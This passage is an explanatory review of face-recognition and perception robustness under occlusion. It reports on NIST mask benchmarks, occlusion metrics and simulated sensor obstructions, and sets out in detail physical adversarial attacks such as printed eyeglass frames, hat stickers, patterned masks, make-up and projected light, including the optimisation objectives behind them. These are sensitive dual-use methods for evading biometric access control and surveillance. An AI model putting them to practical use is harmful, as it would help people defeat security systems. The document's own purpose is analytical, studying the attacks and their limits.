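Error rates depended on a mask's colour as well as the area it covered. Neurotechnology's 2020 algorithm rejected 34.5 per cent of travellers in blue masks and 48.9 per cent in black ones. Many other algorithms also did worse with black masks, and Ngan and colleagues did not know why. Black and blue masks of the same shape hide the same skin, so missing information alone does not explain the difference.

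The problem is more serious when experimenters use a simple shape to represent every possible obstruction. Many studies paste a rectangle over each picture and report the remaining accuracy. Marcu (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Measuring Occlusion Robustness through Data Distortion*, calls this method CutOcclusion and argues that it partly measures how a classifier reacts to rectangles.

Marcu trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, then covered part of the pictures with a rectangle and counted how many more were wrongly assigned to each class. A classifier with ordinary training tended to call the covered pictures trucks, which have strong horizontal and vertical edges, as rectangles do. This suggests that the rectangle did more than remove information, since missing information alone might be expected to spread the extra errors over several classes. Marcu presents the result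 as a demonstration that the bias exists and does not claim to measure its size.

The bias can change which classifier looks best. The CutMix training method pastes rectangles from other pictures into the training examples, so classifiers become used to straight edges. Marcu compared it with a method that uses three fixed, irregular shapes. With a rectangle over 30 per cent of each test picture, accuracy was 82 per cent for CutMix and 66 per cent for the irregular shapes. Part of the 16-point difference may come from training on rectangles, which would help little with a branch or a scarf.

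Marcu's alternative, iOcclusion, compares accuracy on the pictures used for training with accuracy on new ones. If A is accuracy and i is the percentage of pixels covered, then

iOcclusion = | (A(training, i% covered) − A(new, i% covered)) / (A(training, uncovered) − A(new, uncovered)) |

Classifiers usually do better on pictures they trained on than on new ones. Marcu reasons that a robust classifier still recognises many of its training pictures when a small part is covered, so it keeps this advantage. A fragile classifier loses it quickly, and at about 90 per cent coverage both types are close to guessing. Dividing by the gap on uncovered pictures is meant to stop a classifier's general quality from affecting the score. To choose what to cover, Marcu used Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which pixels mattered most to the classifier's answer.

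Suppose two classifiers both score 100 per cent on training pictures and 90 per cent on new ones, a gap of 10 points. With 30 per cent of each picture covered, the first scores 80 per cent on training pictures and 68 per cent on new ones, while the second scores 45 and 43. The gaps are now 12 and 2 points, and dividing each by the original 10 gives iOcclusion scores of 1.2 and 0.2. In Marcu's experiment, the method with three irregular shapes scored 1.45 and CutMix scored 1.16, which reverses the earlier ranking.

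A further test used common and unusual examples from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Covering part of the picture reduced the classifier's accuracy by about the same amount on both groups, but its CutOcclusion score indicated less robustness on the unusual examples because its accuracy on them was lower before anything was covered. The iOcclusion scores for the two groups differed by no more than the margin of error.

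A third classifier that scored 80 per cent on both training and new pictures under occlusion would have no gap and so score zero on the new measure, although it does better than both of the others on new pictures and at least as well on training ones. The score also becomes unstable if the gap on uncovered pictures is close to zero. Calculating it requires the training pictures, and the Grad-CAM version requires access to the model's internals, so the buyer of a gate usually couldn't calculate the score.

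iOcclusion also doesn't give an error rate. Marcu offers it for cases where nobody knows what the occluders will look like. An airport that expects black surgical masks should test with black surgical masks, and any errors that the colour causes belong in the result. For someone who wants to compare classifiers in general, using occluders of several shapes and textures would be a sensible check on any single score.

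### How much a person can tell from one feature

Tests of human examiners give some idea of how much information a partly covered face still contains. Nautilus describes a 2026 NIST study in which Carina Hahn and colleagues tested 27 forensic face specialists who work for the US government. Each specialist saw two similar faces and a covered third face, which belonged to the same person as one of the first two. They could uncover nine features, including the nose, mouth, forehead and ears, one at a time, and a points system rewarded them for uncovering as few as possible.

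The specialists were right about 90 per cent of the time after uncovering one or two features. They chose ears most often. Ears and foreheads led to the most accurate answers, and chins and necks helped least. After the first feature, the specialists adapted their choices to each face.

The task was much easier than the one a border system faces. NIST's *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, the dataset from the study, covers 24 trials with only three pictures in each. A specialist had to decide which of two people matched, so guessing would have been right half the time. An ear may be enough to tell two people apart but not to find one person among a million. At a gate, there may also be no correct match, because the traveller may be a stranger whom the system should reject. The 90 per cent figure therefore can't be compared with the false non-match rates for masks, and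 Hahn's team did not intend the experiment to mimic real conditions.

Deepglint's algorithm, one of the better ones, recognised more than 95 per cent of travellers with a blue mask up to their eyes. This suggests that a small part of a face can carry a good deal of information about identity. When another algorithm fails on the same pictures, missing information is probably not the only reason.

### Dirt and blocked sensors on cars

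Mud on the lens can block part of a car camera's view, and the car's other sensors can fail too. Occluded nuScenes (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025, in *Descriptor*) adds simulated obstructions to nuScenes, a well-known collection of city driving recordings. The recordings come from six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The obstructions don't change the positions of cars, people and road markings, so researchers can reuse the original labels as the correct answers.

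Each obstruction has one or more parameters that set its severity. For water on the lens, the software first blurs the picture and then blends in a layer of droplets:

new pixel = (1 − α) × blurred pixel + α × droplet pixel

The droplet's opacity α is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. If the blurred pixel has a value of 120 and the droplet 220, the result is 130 at the lowest setting and 150 at the highest. The dirt effect uses the same three settings, but the software scatters patches over a 10-by-10 grid and makes them stronger where the picture is bright. Two other camera effects imitate scratches and a thin haze.

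For radar, the scripts can switch off one of the five sensors, delete up to 99 per cent of the detected points or shift the points at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres. For lidar, they can delete random points, all points on one side of the car or all points within a chosen angle. A 30-degree wedge in front of the car covers a twelfth of all directions, including the most important one for a car moving forward.

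Different obstructions can degrade a picture by very different amounts at the same opacity. Kumar and colleagues compared clean and obstructed pictures by structural similarity, a measure of how far two pictures share the same shapes and contrast. At an opacity of 0.2, dirt reduced similarity by 0.73 and water by only 0.29. Raising the opacity from 0.1 to 0.2 made almost no difference for water but greatly increased the damage from dirt. A claim that a car "tolerates level 2 occlusion" would therefore mean little unless it specified the type of obstruction.

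Three perception models did worse on obstructed data. A model that marks the area occupied by vehicles fell from 47.4 to 34.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct area, a relative loss of 27.6 per cent. One that maps the road lost 15.2 per cent, and one that detects objects lost 14.1 per cent. The models had different tasks and measures, so these losses don't show which is the most robust. Kumar and colleagues also don't state how severe the obstruction was for each figure, so the results are hard to apply to a particular car.

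The simulated obstructions only approximate real ones. For example, the script that imitates fog in lidar data deletes near and far points with equal probability, while real fog hides distant objects first. A car that passes the simulated test might still fail to detect a distant lorry in real fog.

### From a benchmark to an expected error rate

Benchmark figures are most useful when the operator knows what people will be wearing. Suppose one traveller in ten wears a blue mask at the usual height and the rest wear none. With the July 2020 figures, Deepglint's algorithm would wrongly reject 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 2.37, or about 0.6 per cent of travellers, and Idemia's about 7.5 per cent. If half the travellers wore masks, the rates would rise to 1.4 and 32.9 per cent. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's pictures resemble those at the gate, and it must be redone whenever mask-wearing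 habits change, as they did in 2020.

The same calculation is not possible for an attacker, because an average over ordinary occluders does not include the one she has chosen. Each of NIST's masks was a single plain colour, and Ngan and colleagues expressly excluded patterned masks, including those advertised as defeating face recognition. The 200 million comparisons between different people involved only zero-effort impostors, and NIST fed stored pictures directly to the algorithms, without presentation attack detection. To find out how well a chosen pattern works, experimenters have to design it, print it and wear it in front of a camera.

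## The eyeglass-frame experiments of 2016 and 2019

In 2016, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter designed and printed patterned eyeglass frames, and the first three wore the frames in front of a camera. Wei and colleagues credit this study with establishing the basic approach to physical attacks on face recognition. The networks attacked in the study were among the best of their day, but developers have since moved to embedding models such as ArcFace, so its success rates are not valid estimates for a face-recognition gate on sale now.

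### The three models

The largest model was VGG-Face, the classifier that Fawzi and Frossard also fooled with black rectangles. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 pictures of each of 2,622 celebrities. It scored 98.95 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions.

VGG-Face's list of names did not include any of the researchers. A closed-set model gives a stranger the wrong name with or without the frames, so VGG-Face could not show whether the frames helped the researchers to dodge recognition. Sharif and colleagues therefore trained two more models that could recognise them. One covered ten people, five from their laboratory and five celebrities. The other covered 143 people, the three researchers who would wear the frames and 140 celebrities. Both models reused the first 37 of VGG-Face's 39 layers and added a new final stage,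 trained on about 40 pictures per person. On pictures kept aside for testing, the smaller model was 97.43 per cent accurate and the larger one 96.75 per cent.

### From a faint change to a pair of frames

The attack needs a number that measures how far the model is from a given answer. This number is called the loss. In simplified form, for a photograph x and a name c, it is

L(x, c) = −ln p(c | x)

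where p(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to that name. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. If r is the change to the photograph, an impersonator looks for the r that makes L(x + r, target's name) as small as possible. A dodger looks for the r that makes L(x + r, her own name) as large as possible.

Both searches use gradient descent. For each pixel the attacker may alter, the software calculates which direction of change would improve the result. It then changes all those pixels slightly and repeats the process, up to 300 times in this study. The method doesn't guarantee the best possible pattern, but it often finds one that works.

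Sharif and colleagues first allowed changes anywhere on the face. They simulated attacks on VGG-Face by 20 people, using three photographs of each person, and every dodging and impersonation attempt succeeded. The changes averaged only 1.7 levels per pixel.

Nobody could carry out this attack in front of a camera, because the average printing and scanning error of 22.9 levels is much larger than the changes the attack makes. The error also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38.2. If the attack depends on raising one pixel from 120 to 122, that pixel might come out at 97 or 145 after printing, and its neighbours would be wrong by other amounts. There is also no practical way to tint skin that precisely.

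The researchers therefore restricted the changes to a pair of frames and let the colours there vary as much as necessary. According to the geometric estimate described earlier, this should require a total change about 3.9 times as large. The restriction made little difference to the success of digital attacks. Dodging succeeded in every attempt on all three models, and impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the two smaller ones. On VGG-Face, impersonation succeeded in 55 of 60 attempts (91.67 per cent). The researchers suspected that with 2,622 names, other people's regions sometimes lie between the attacker's and the target's, so the pattern has to cross several boundaries.

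### Making the pattern survive a camera

A pattern computed for one photograph may stop working when the wearer moves. Sharif and colleagues added four requirements to deal with movement, camera noise and printing.

The first was that one pattern had to work on many photographs. The software minimised the sum of the losses over a set X of pictures of the attacker in slightly different poses, rather than the loss for a single picture. A pattern that works only because of a chance detail in one picture gives a high total loss.

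The second requirement was that the pattern still work when the glasses slip. At every step of the search, the software randomly moved the frames by up to three pixels in each direction and rotated them by up to four degrees, so only patterns that still worked after these movements kept improving.

The third was smoothness, which the researchers measured by total variation:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² )

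Here r(i, j) is the value of the pattern in row i and column j. The formula compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right, then adds the results over the whole pattern. If a pixel differs from those neighbours by 0.3 and 0.4, it contributes 0.5. A pixel in a patch of uniform colour contributes nothing. Cameras do not accurately capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so they distort a speckled pattern more than a blotchy one. Smooth patches also look more natural.

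Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, found that encouraging smoothness by penalising total variation from the start of the search made digital attacks less successful. Their physical tests, however, used printed photographs of faces rather than worn frames.

The fourth requirement concerned ink. A printer can produce only some of the colours a screen can show. The researchers printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour range, photographed it and reduced the resulting colours to a representative set P of 30. The non-printability score of a pixel is the product of its distances from all the colours in P:

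NPS(pixel) = Π |pixel − p|, over every p in P

If the pixel matches a printable colour exactly, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. The pattern's score is the sum of these products over all its pixels.

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes this score differently, as the squared distance to the nearest printable colour, which can change how colours rank. Suppose P has only two colours, and one pixel lies 0.3 from both while another lies 0.2 from one and 0.9 from the other. The products of these distances are 0.09 and 0.18, so the first pixel counts as more printable, but the second would count as more printable if only the nearest colour mattered.

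The full problem for an impersonator was to find the r that minimises

Σ L(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

with the sum taken over all x in X. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much smoothness and printability matter relative to fooling the model. For dodging, the first term becomes −Σ L(x + r, own name). Each step took about 53 seconds on a laptop with 30 photographs, so a pattern could take more than four hours, and the researchers could not try many values of the constants.

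Printers reproduce even printable colours inaccurately, but some of the error is consistent, so the researchers corrected for it in a separate step after the search. They recorded which colour the printer produced for each colour they requested, then requested whichever one would print closest to the colour they wanted.

It remains unclear how much the ink restriction weakens an attack. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared patterns meant to hide vehicles from aerial cameras, changing only the available colours. In simulation, limiting the patterns to one printer's measured colours made the attack stronger against three of six image-labelling models and weaker against some other systems. When Shrestha's team printed the decals, they detected no effect, though their test could not rule out a success rate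 as high as the 12 per cent in simulation. They describe the 2016 score as relying on a fixed palette, but Sharif's team had photographed the output of their own printer.

### Three people wear the frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer printed the patterns on an ordinary inkjet printer, at about 22 cents a pair, and attached them to real glasses. They photographed each other in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions and small changes of pose. They took 30 to 50 pictures per session. They wore no frames in the first session, and the models identified them correctly in every picture.

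Each person then tried dodging and impersonation against both models, with impersonation targets chosen at random. The last column counts only pictures in which the target's probability exceeded a threshold of 0.85 for the ten-person model and 0.90 for the 143-person model.

| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
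| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Dodging was easier than impersonation, as the researchers expected. Even in the attacker's worst case, the model misidentified four out of five pictures as someone else. Impersonation worked either nearly every time or about one time in six, and the size of the model does not explain the difference. The researchers think some targets are particularly hard for some people to imitate. They tried each pairing only once, so nobody can tell whether the face, the target or the particular pattern was responsible.

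Sharif reached his 80 per cent success rate only with larger frames. His first pair covered about 6 per cent of the picture and never fooled the ten-person model. He was the only person who wore glasses in the training pictures, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him. Frames covering 10 per cent of the picture overcame this but were more noticeable. He also wore the larger size when he tried to impersonate Clive Owen. A model that has learned to associate glasses with one person can be harder for that person to dodge, for reasons unrelated to security.

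Each percentage is a share of the pictures from one session with one printed pattern. Forty pictures of the same man in the same room provide much less information than one picture each of forty men. The results show that the attack can work on a real face, but three wearers are too few to estimate how often it would work for other people.

A success rate of one in six may still be enough if the system allows unlimited attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. But it is doubtful that they are independent, and in both of the one-in-six cases no picture exceeded the threshold.

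### A threshold that stopped every ordinary impostor

Sharif and colleagues set the ten-person model's acceptance threshold at 0.85 because it gave a good balance on their test pictures. At that threshold, the model accepted genuine people 92.31 per cent of the time and no zero-effort impostors. Attackers wearing the frames still got past it, although these figures alone would have given an owner good reason to think the system secure. Bauer passed as Milla Jovovich in 48.48 per cent of his pictures and Bhagavatula passed as Sharif in 75 per cent of hers, but Sharif never passed as Clive Owen.

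The two sets of figures are compatible because they describe different people. The false acceptance rate came from pictures of people who happened to resemble someone else, and that resemblance seldom raised a wrong name's probability above the 0.85 threshold. The search for a frame pattern directly raises the target's probability. When Bauer wore the frames, the model gave Jovovich's name an average probability of 0.78, and about half of his pictures were above the threshold.

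If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 300 trials without an error are still compatible with one false acceptance in 100. A larger test would have lowered that bound but would not have revealed the problem, because none of its zero-effort impostors would have been wearing these frames.

The owner could raise the threshold, but the system would then reject more genuine people. At 0.90, the 143-person model accepted 92.01 per cent of genuine people and 0.4 per cent of impostors. A threshold high enough to eliminate false acceptances would have cut genuine acceptance to 41.42 per cent, which the researchers considered unusable. At 0.90, Bauer still passed as John Malkovich and Sharif as Carson Daly in every picture.

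### A commercial service and a face detector

For all the results so far, the researchers knew the model's parameters. They also tried Face++, a commercial recognition service that they could only query. They trained it on the same pictures as the ten-person model. For each new picture, it returned the three most likely names with confidence scores.

Glasses with random colours were enough for dodging on several pictures, so the researchers concentrated on impersonation. They used particle swarm optimisation, which improves a group of candidate patterns together. It began with 25 random patterns and repeatedly moved each one towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best pattern in the group. The researchers judged each candidate by

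rank of target × (confidence in top name ÷ confidence in target)

If the target came second with a confidence of 30 and the top name had 60, the value was 2 × 60/30, or 4. It reached its minimum of 1 when the target came first. If the target was not among the three names, the search had no guide, so it was directed at one of the names that did appear, which might then lead to the real target.

Sharif and colleagues tested four pairs of attacker and target, three times each, and succeeded every time. The attacks took an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so that limit would not have slowed the attack.

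This test was entirely digital, and the service had only ten names to choose from. The experiment is good evidence that keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection when an attacker can see confidence scores, but it doesn't show that the attack could have worked in front of a camera running Face++.

In another digital test, the researchers attacked the Viola–Jones face detector. It puts each part of a picture through a series of increasingly complex checks and discards the part as soon as it fails one, so an attacker needs to make it fail only one. Gradient descent doesn't work on the checks' yes-or-no cut-offs, so the researchers replaced them with smooth approximations while computing the attack. The detector then missed 19 of 20 faces, but the average change of 16 levels per pixel was visible. When the researchers added accessories such as glasses, a blond wig and a winter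 hat before altering the pixels, it missed all 20 with an average change of 3 levels. Viola–Jones is now outdated, so this result has little bearing on current detectors.

### What the 2016 experiments left out

The three wearers had designed the attack themselves, were enrolled in the models, and knew how to stand and hold their heads. A thief would have to collect suitable photographs of herself, obtain the model and deal with the building's lighting. The fixed distance and windowless room removed much of the variation found in street camera footage. The researchers acknowledge that their conditions cover only some of those found in practice, but consider them realistic for access control inside a building.

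The smaller model also covered only ten people, but other researchers kept using models of this size. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) used the same frames to test defences on another ten-person version of VGG-Face.

There was also no comparison with plain glasses. The ordinary pictures showed bare faces, so the dodging figures combine the effect of the pattern with the effect of wearing any glasses. Shrestha and colleagues used a similar control in their 2026 work on aerial decals. They compared each pattern with an object of the same size and found that much of the apparent success against detectors came simply from an object being present.

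The researchers did not ask onlookers what they noticed. Sharif and colleagues argued that glasses are natural to wear and that recognition failures would look accidental, but they left testing with human subjects to later work.

### A network that designs glasses

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), the same four researchers wanted to make frames that people would take for ordinary ones. They could not express "ordinary" as a formula, so they trained a network on examples of ordinary frames.

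Their method adapts generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. A generator turns 25 random numbers into a picture of eyeglass frames, and a discriminator learns to tell real designs from generated ones. The generator learns to produce frames that the discriminator classifies as real. The researchers added the face recognition model as a third network, which stays fixed, and also rewarded the generator for making that model misidentify the wearer. For dodging, the reward is the total probability of all the other names minus the probability of the wearer's own. If the model assigns the wearer's name a probability of 0.90, the reward is 0.10 − 0.90, or −0.80. If that probability falls to 0.05, the reward rises to 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.90.

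To gather real designs, the researchers collected 26,520 pictures from web searches and kept the 8,340 that showed only glasses on a white background. They copied the colours and textures onto a single frame shape and shifted the colours into the range their printer could produce. The generator learned printable, plausible patterns from these examples, so it didn't need separate penalties for roughness and unprintable colours.

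They attacked four models. Two were versions of VGG-Face and two of OpenFace, with one version of each trained to recognize ten people and the other 143. OpenFace is much smaller, with 3.7 million parameters compared with about 269 million for VGG-Face.

This time the researchers also tested ordinary glasses. Before they adjusted the VGG models, digitally added frames with no adversarial design caused dodging in 8 per cent of cases on the smaller model and 27 per cent on the larger. They put this down to some people never wearing glasses in the training pictures. Adding pictures with ordinary frames to the training data reduced the rates to 5 per cent or less. On the OpenFace models the rates stayed at 14 and 22 per cent, and the larger model was right only about 86 per cent of the time without an attack, so the same attack success rate is less impressive against OpenFace than against VGG.

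### Results on real faces

The same three people wore the new frames, again in a windowless room at a fixed distance from the camera. They moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, which gave about 75 usable video frames per attack. For comparison, they also wore frames made by the 2016 method. The table averages each wearer's published results over the four models.

| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, generator | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, generator |
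|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |

Across all three wearers, the dodging rate rose from 67 to 97 per cent, and the lowest rate for any wearer and model was 81 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from one wearer, Sharif, because the older method already worked about as well as it could for the other two.

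Average impersonation success rose from 31 to 68 per cent, but the way targets were selected inflates the second figure. When an attempt failed, often because the pattern contained colours too extreme to print well, the researchers picked another target at random. They tried 22 targets to obtain 12 results. If the ten abandoned targets count as zero, the average drops to about 37 per cent. The comparison with the 2016 method also uses only the 12 remaining targets, which probably favours the generator. The 12 results ranged from 3 per cent, for Bhagavatula impersonating Daniel Radcliffe, to 100 per cent.

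Thresholds again made a large difference. Sharif and colleagues chose each model's threshold to keep false acceptances between 0 and 2 per cent. More than a fifth of the video frames still passed as the target in eight of the 12 cases, but none did in the other four. One of those four was Bauer's impersonation of Milla Jovovich. The model ranked Jovovich first in 88 per cent of frames, but never with a high enough probability to meet the threshold.

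### Light and head movement

In a second experiment, the researchers placed a lamp to one side of the wearer and varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a bright shop. They had measured how the printed colours change with brightness and included this in the generator's training. Dodging succeeded in 96 per cent of pictures and impersonation in 61 per cent. Without this lighting model, Sharif's average success rate for dodging fell from 88 to 40 per cent, although with so few tests that difference could be chance (p = 0.06). The wearers kept their heads still, so the researchers did not test changes in light and pose together.

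Combining all the pictures, the researchers estimated how each factor affected the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. On the VGG models, each degree that the wearer turned her head sideways, up or down multiplied the odds by 0.94, so ten degrees multiplied them by about 0.54. An attack that worked 90 per cent of the time from straight ahead would still work about 83 per cent of the time at ten degrees. On the OpenFace models, tilting the head up or down made success more likely, so an awkward camera angle is not a dependable protection. The head angles also covered a narrow range, about 17 degrees from side to side and 13 up and down, and a camera high on a wall may capture faces at steeper angles.

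The same analysis supports the 2016 emphasis on printability. The odds of success were about two thirds lower for the least printable frames than for the most printable ones.

### One set of frames for many people

So far, each pattern had been made for one wearer. A set that worked for anyone would be more useful to criminals, because a buyer would not need technical skill or access to the model. Sharif and colleagues tested this digitally on the two 143-person models. They trained generators on pictures of up to 100 people, grouped into clusters of similar faces, and tried the resulting frames on people whose pictures they had not used in training.

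When the frames were trained on 100 people, a set of ten pairs let 92 per cent of the remaining people dodge the VGG model and 94 per cent dodge OpenFace. With only five people and five pairs, more than half could. A person counted as successful if at least one pair in the set worked for her, so these figures don't give the success rate of a single pair, and she would need to know which one to wear. The researchers also chose the best pairs using the same pictures on which they reported the results, so the figures are optimistic. But they made the task harder by using pictures that the models recognised with high confidence. Nobody printed or wore these shared frames.

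The other obstacle for an attacker is access to the model, so the researchers replayed videos of successful dodging to test whether eyeglass frames made for one network also fooled the other. Between 44 and 52 per cent of the video frames that had fooled a VGG model also fooled the OpenFace model of the same size, compared with 20 to 28 per cent in the other direction. Some of these errors would have occurred with ordinary glasses, particularly on OpenFace. The test covered only dodging. Impersonation is harder to transfer because the second model must make one particular mistake.

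### What people thought of the patterns

Unlike the 2016 study, the 2019 study also included a test with human subjects. In it, 301 participants in the United States each labelled 30 pictures of frames, half of them based on real designs, as either real or generated by an algorithm.

Participants labelled 61 per cent of the real designs as real. For patterns made for physical attacks, the figure was 45 per cent with the generator and 34 per cent with the 2016 method. The best 14 per cent of the generator's physical patterns did as well as the better half of the real designs. An attacker who can produce many patterns could therefore choose a convincing one, provided it also fools the model. Participants took 38 per cent of the patterns made to work for many people for real, compared with 52 per cent of the digital patterns made for one wearer.

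The participants saw only flat pictures of frames, all of the same shape, with no one wearing them. They also knew that some patterns were artificial and were looking for them. A guard at a gate has no such warning and may ignore colourful glasses, but he can see whether the front of the frames is glossy paper. He may also know what the woman on the pass looks like, and although Bauer's frames led the model to identify him as Milla Jovovich, they did not make him look like her to people.

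## Experiments with stickers, masks, make-up and projected light

Sharif and colleagues attacked classifiers that choose from a fixed list of names. Later experimenters have mostly attacked embedding models such as ArcFace and FaceNet, using hats, masks, cosmetics and projectors as well as glasses.

### Attacking a similarity score

Against an embedding model, the attacker tries to change the similarity between two embeddings instead of the probability of a name. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between embeddings a and b:

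cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Let e be the embedding on file for the wearer, and f(x, p) the embedding of photograph x when she wears pattern p. A dodger looks for the p that minimises

E[ cos( f(x, p), e ) ]

where E is the average over many photographs, with changes of pose and light. An impersonator replaces e with the target's embedding and maximises the average. Most studies also penalise abrupt colour changes, as the 2016 study did.

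Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the system has stored the embedding (0.6, 0.8) for an employee, and a photograph of her bare face gives (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.96. A sticker changes the photograph's embedding to (0.96, −0.28), and the similarity falls to 0.35. The system no longer recognises her if its threshold is 0.42, but still does if its threshold is 0.33.

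If a colleague's embedding is (0.28, −0.96), the sticker also raises her similarity to him from −0.35 to 0.54, and both systems would accept her as him. Such a coincidence is much less likely when embeddings have hundreds of numbers, because far more directions lead away from her record than towards his.

### Hats, masks and make-up

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, put a printed rectangular sticker on the front of a hat. They computed a separate sticker for each of ten people, aged 5 to 36, with full knowledge of an ArcFace model. They photographed each person in the plain hat and then with the sticker, to separate the sticker's effect from the hat's. In most cases, the sticker lowered the wearer's similarity to their own record by more than 0.5, and only one person's similarity was still above 0.2. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose similarity was already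 lower in the plain hat.

Komkov and Petiushko considered digital images easy to attack and concentrated on real photographs. They give no success rate, because it would depend on the similarity threshold for a match. On one benchmark, ArcFace's threshold ranged from 0.328 for a false acceptance rate of one in ten to 0.823 for one in a thousand. Nine of the ten people who wore the sticker would have gone unrecognised at any threshold in that range. The sticker also lowered similarity on other models, but by less.

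A face mask covers much more of the face, and wearing one has attracted little attention since 2020. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) used 500 pictures of 100 people to compute one pattern meant to work for any wearer, then printed it on fabric. In digital tests on nine models, all versions of ArcFace, CosFace or MagFace, the pattern lowered similarity more than the other masks they tried. In a physical test with a surveillance camera, the system identified 3.34 per cent of people in the patterned mask, compared with at least 83.34 per cent in every other mask. Those percentages correspond to one and 25 people in a group of 30. With a group that small, one identification is compatible with a true rate as high as 17 per cent.

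Some of an adversarial mask's effect comes simply from covering the face. On one ArcFace model, Zolfi and colleagues found that a plain blue mask cut average similarity to the wearer's stored embedding from 0.73 to 0.40. When the stored embedding used masked pictures as well as unmasked ones, average similarity was 0.55 for people in blue masks and 0.68 for people without masks.

Make-up is harder for a guard to object to. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) used FaceNet to design everyday make-up for each of 20 people, and a make-up artist copied the designs onto their faces. The researchers then tested the make-up on ArcFace, which they had not used in the design. On digital pictures, all 20 people evaded both models, while random make-up of similar strength fooled neither. When the participants walked down a corridor past two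 cameras, ArcFace recognised them in 47.57 per cent of frames without make-up, 33.73 per cent with random make-up and 1.22 per cent with the computed make-up.

The corridor system raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames, and the computed make-up prevented every alert. The system still recognised eight of the 20 people in at least one frame, so one that reacted to a single frame would have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms. One woman evaded both cameras with random make-up.

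Presentation attack detection, also called anti-spoofing, catches flat patterns more easily than 3D ones. Wei and colleagues describe AT3D, a textured 3D mesh that the attacker prints and wears on her face. Its designers searched over the coefficients of a standard 3D face model instead of adjusting every point on the surface, which made the attack transfer better to other face recognition models. In physical tests, the meshes got past several commercial anti-spoofing checks.

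Projected light leaves nothing on the face. ALPA, also described by Wei and colleagues, used an ordinary projector and a camera, and corrected the pattern's position and colours. The later ProjAttacker also modelled how skin reflects light and how a camera processes the picture. Both need suitable room lighting and a projector pointed at the person's face, so they are easier to demonstrate in a laboratory than to use at a gate.

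### Why a pattern that fools one model may fail on another

The make-up designed on FaceNet was no less effective against ArcFace, at least on digital pictures. Printed patterns often do much worse when moved to another model. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, measured the difference using digital patterns shaped like an eyeglass frame. They computed the patterns on ArcFace and tested them on 400 pairs of pictures for each attack goal.

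| Goal and method | ArcFace (source) | CosFace (unseen) | FaceNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, free choice of pixels | 98.75% | 18.00% | 64.75% |
| Dodging, face-like features | 99.75% | 61.00% | 93.75% |
| Impersonation, free choice of pixels | 99.00% | 31.00% | 23.25% |
| Impersonation, face-like features | 100% | 58.25% | 46.25% |
| Impersonation, pasted from a photograph of the target | 47.25% | 37.00% | 30.00% |

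Success on the source model is a poor predictor of success on other models. The unconstrained search did worse at impersonation on the unseen models than pasting in the same region of the target's face.

The likely reason is overfitting to the source model. Two networks trained on faces respond similarly to real facial features, but may respond differently to a strange pattern unlike anything in their training data. A search that can change pixels freely finds whatever affects the source model most, including patterns that exploit its peculiarities. Xiao and colleagues found a sign of this overfitting when they gradually allowed larger changes to the pixels, and success on unseen models rose at first and then fell.

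As a remedy, they used a generative prior. They searched over the inputs of a network that generates realistic faces, so that the pattern consisted of face-like features. When they used a generator trained on cars instead, the patterns still succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time on ArcFace, but only about 10 per cent on CosFace and FaceNet. The network therefore has to generate faces for the method to work. The method also depends on the source model. With FaceNet as the source, it raised impersonation success on ArcFace only from 24 to 27.5 per cent.

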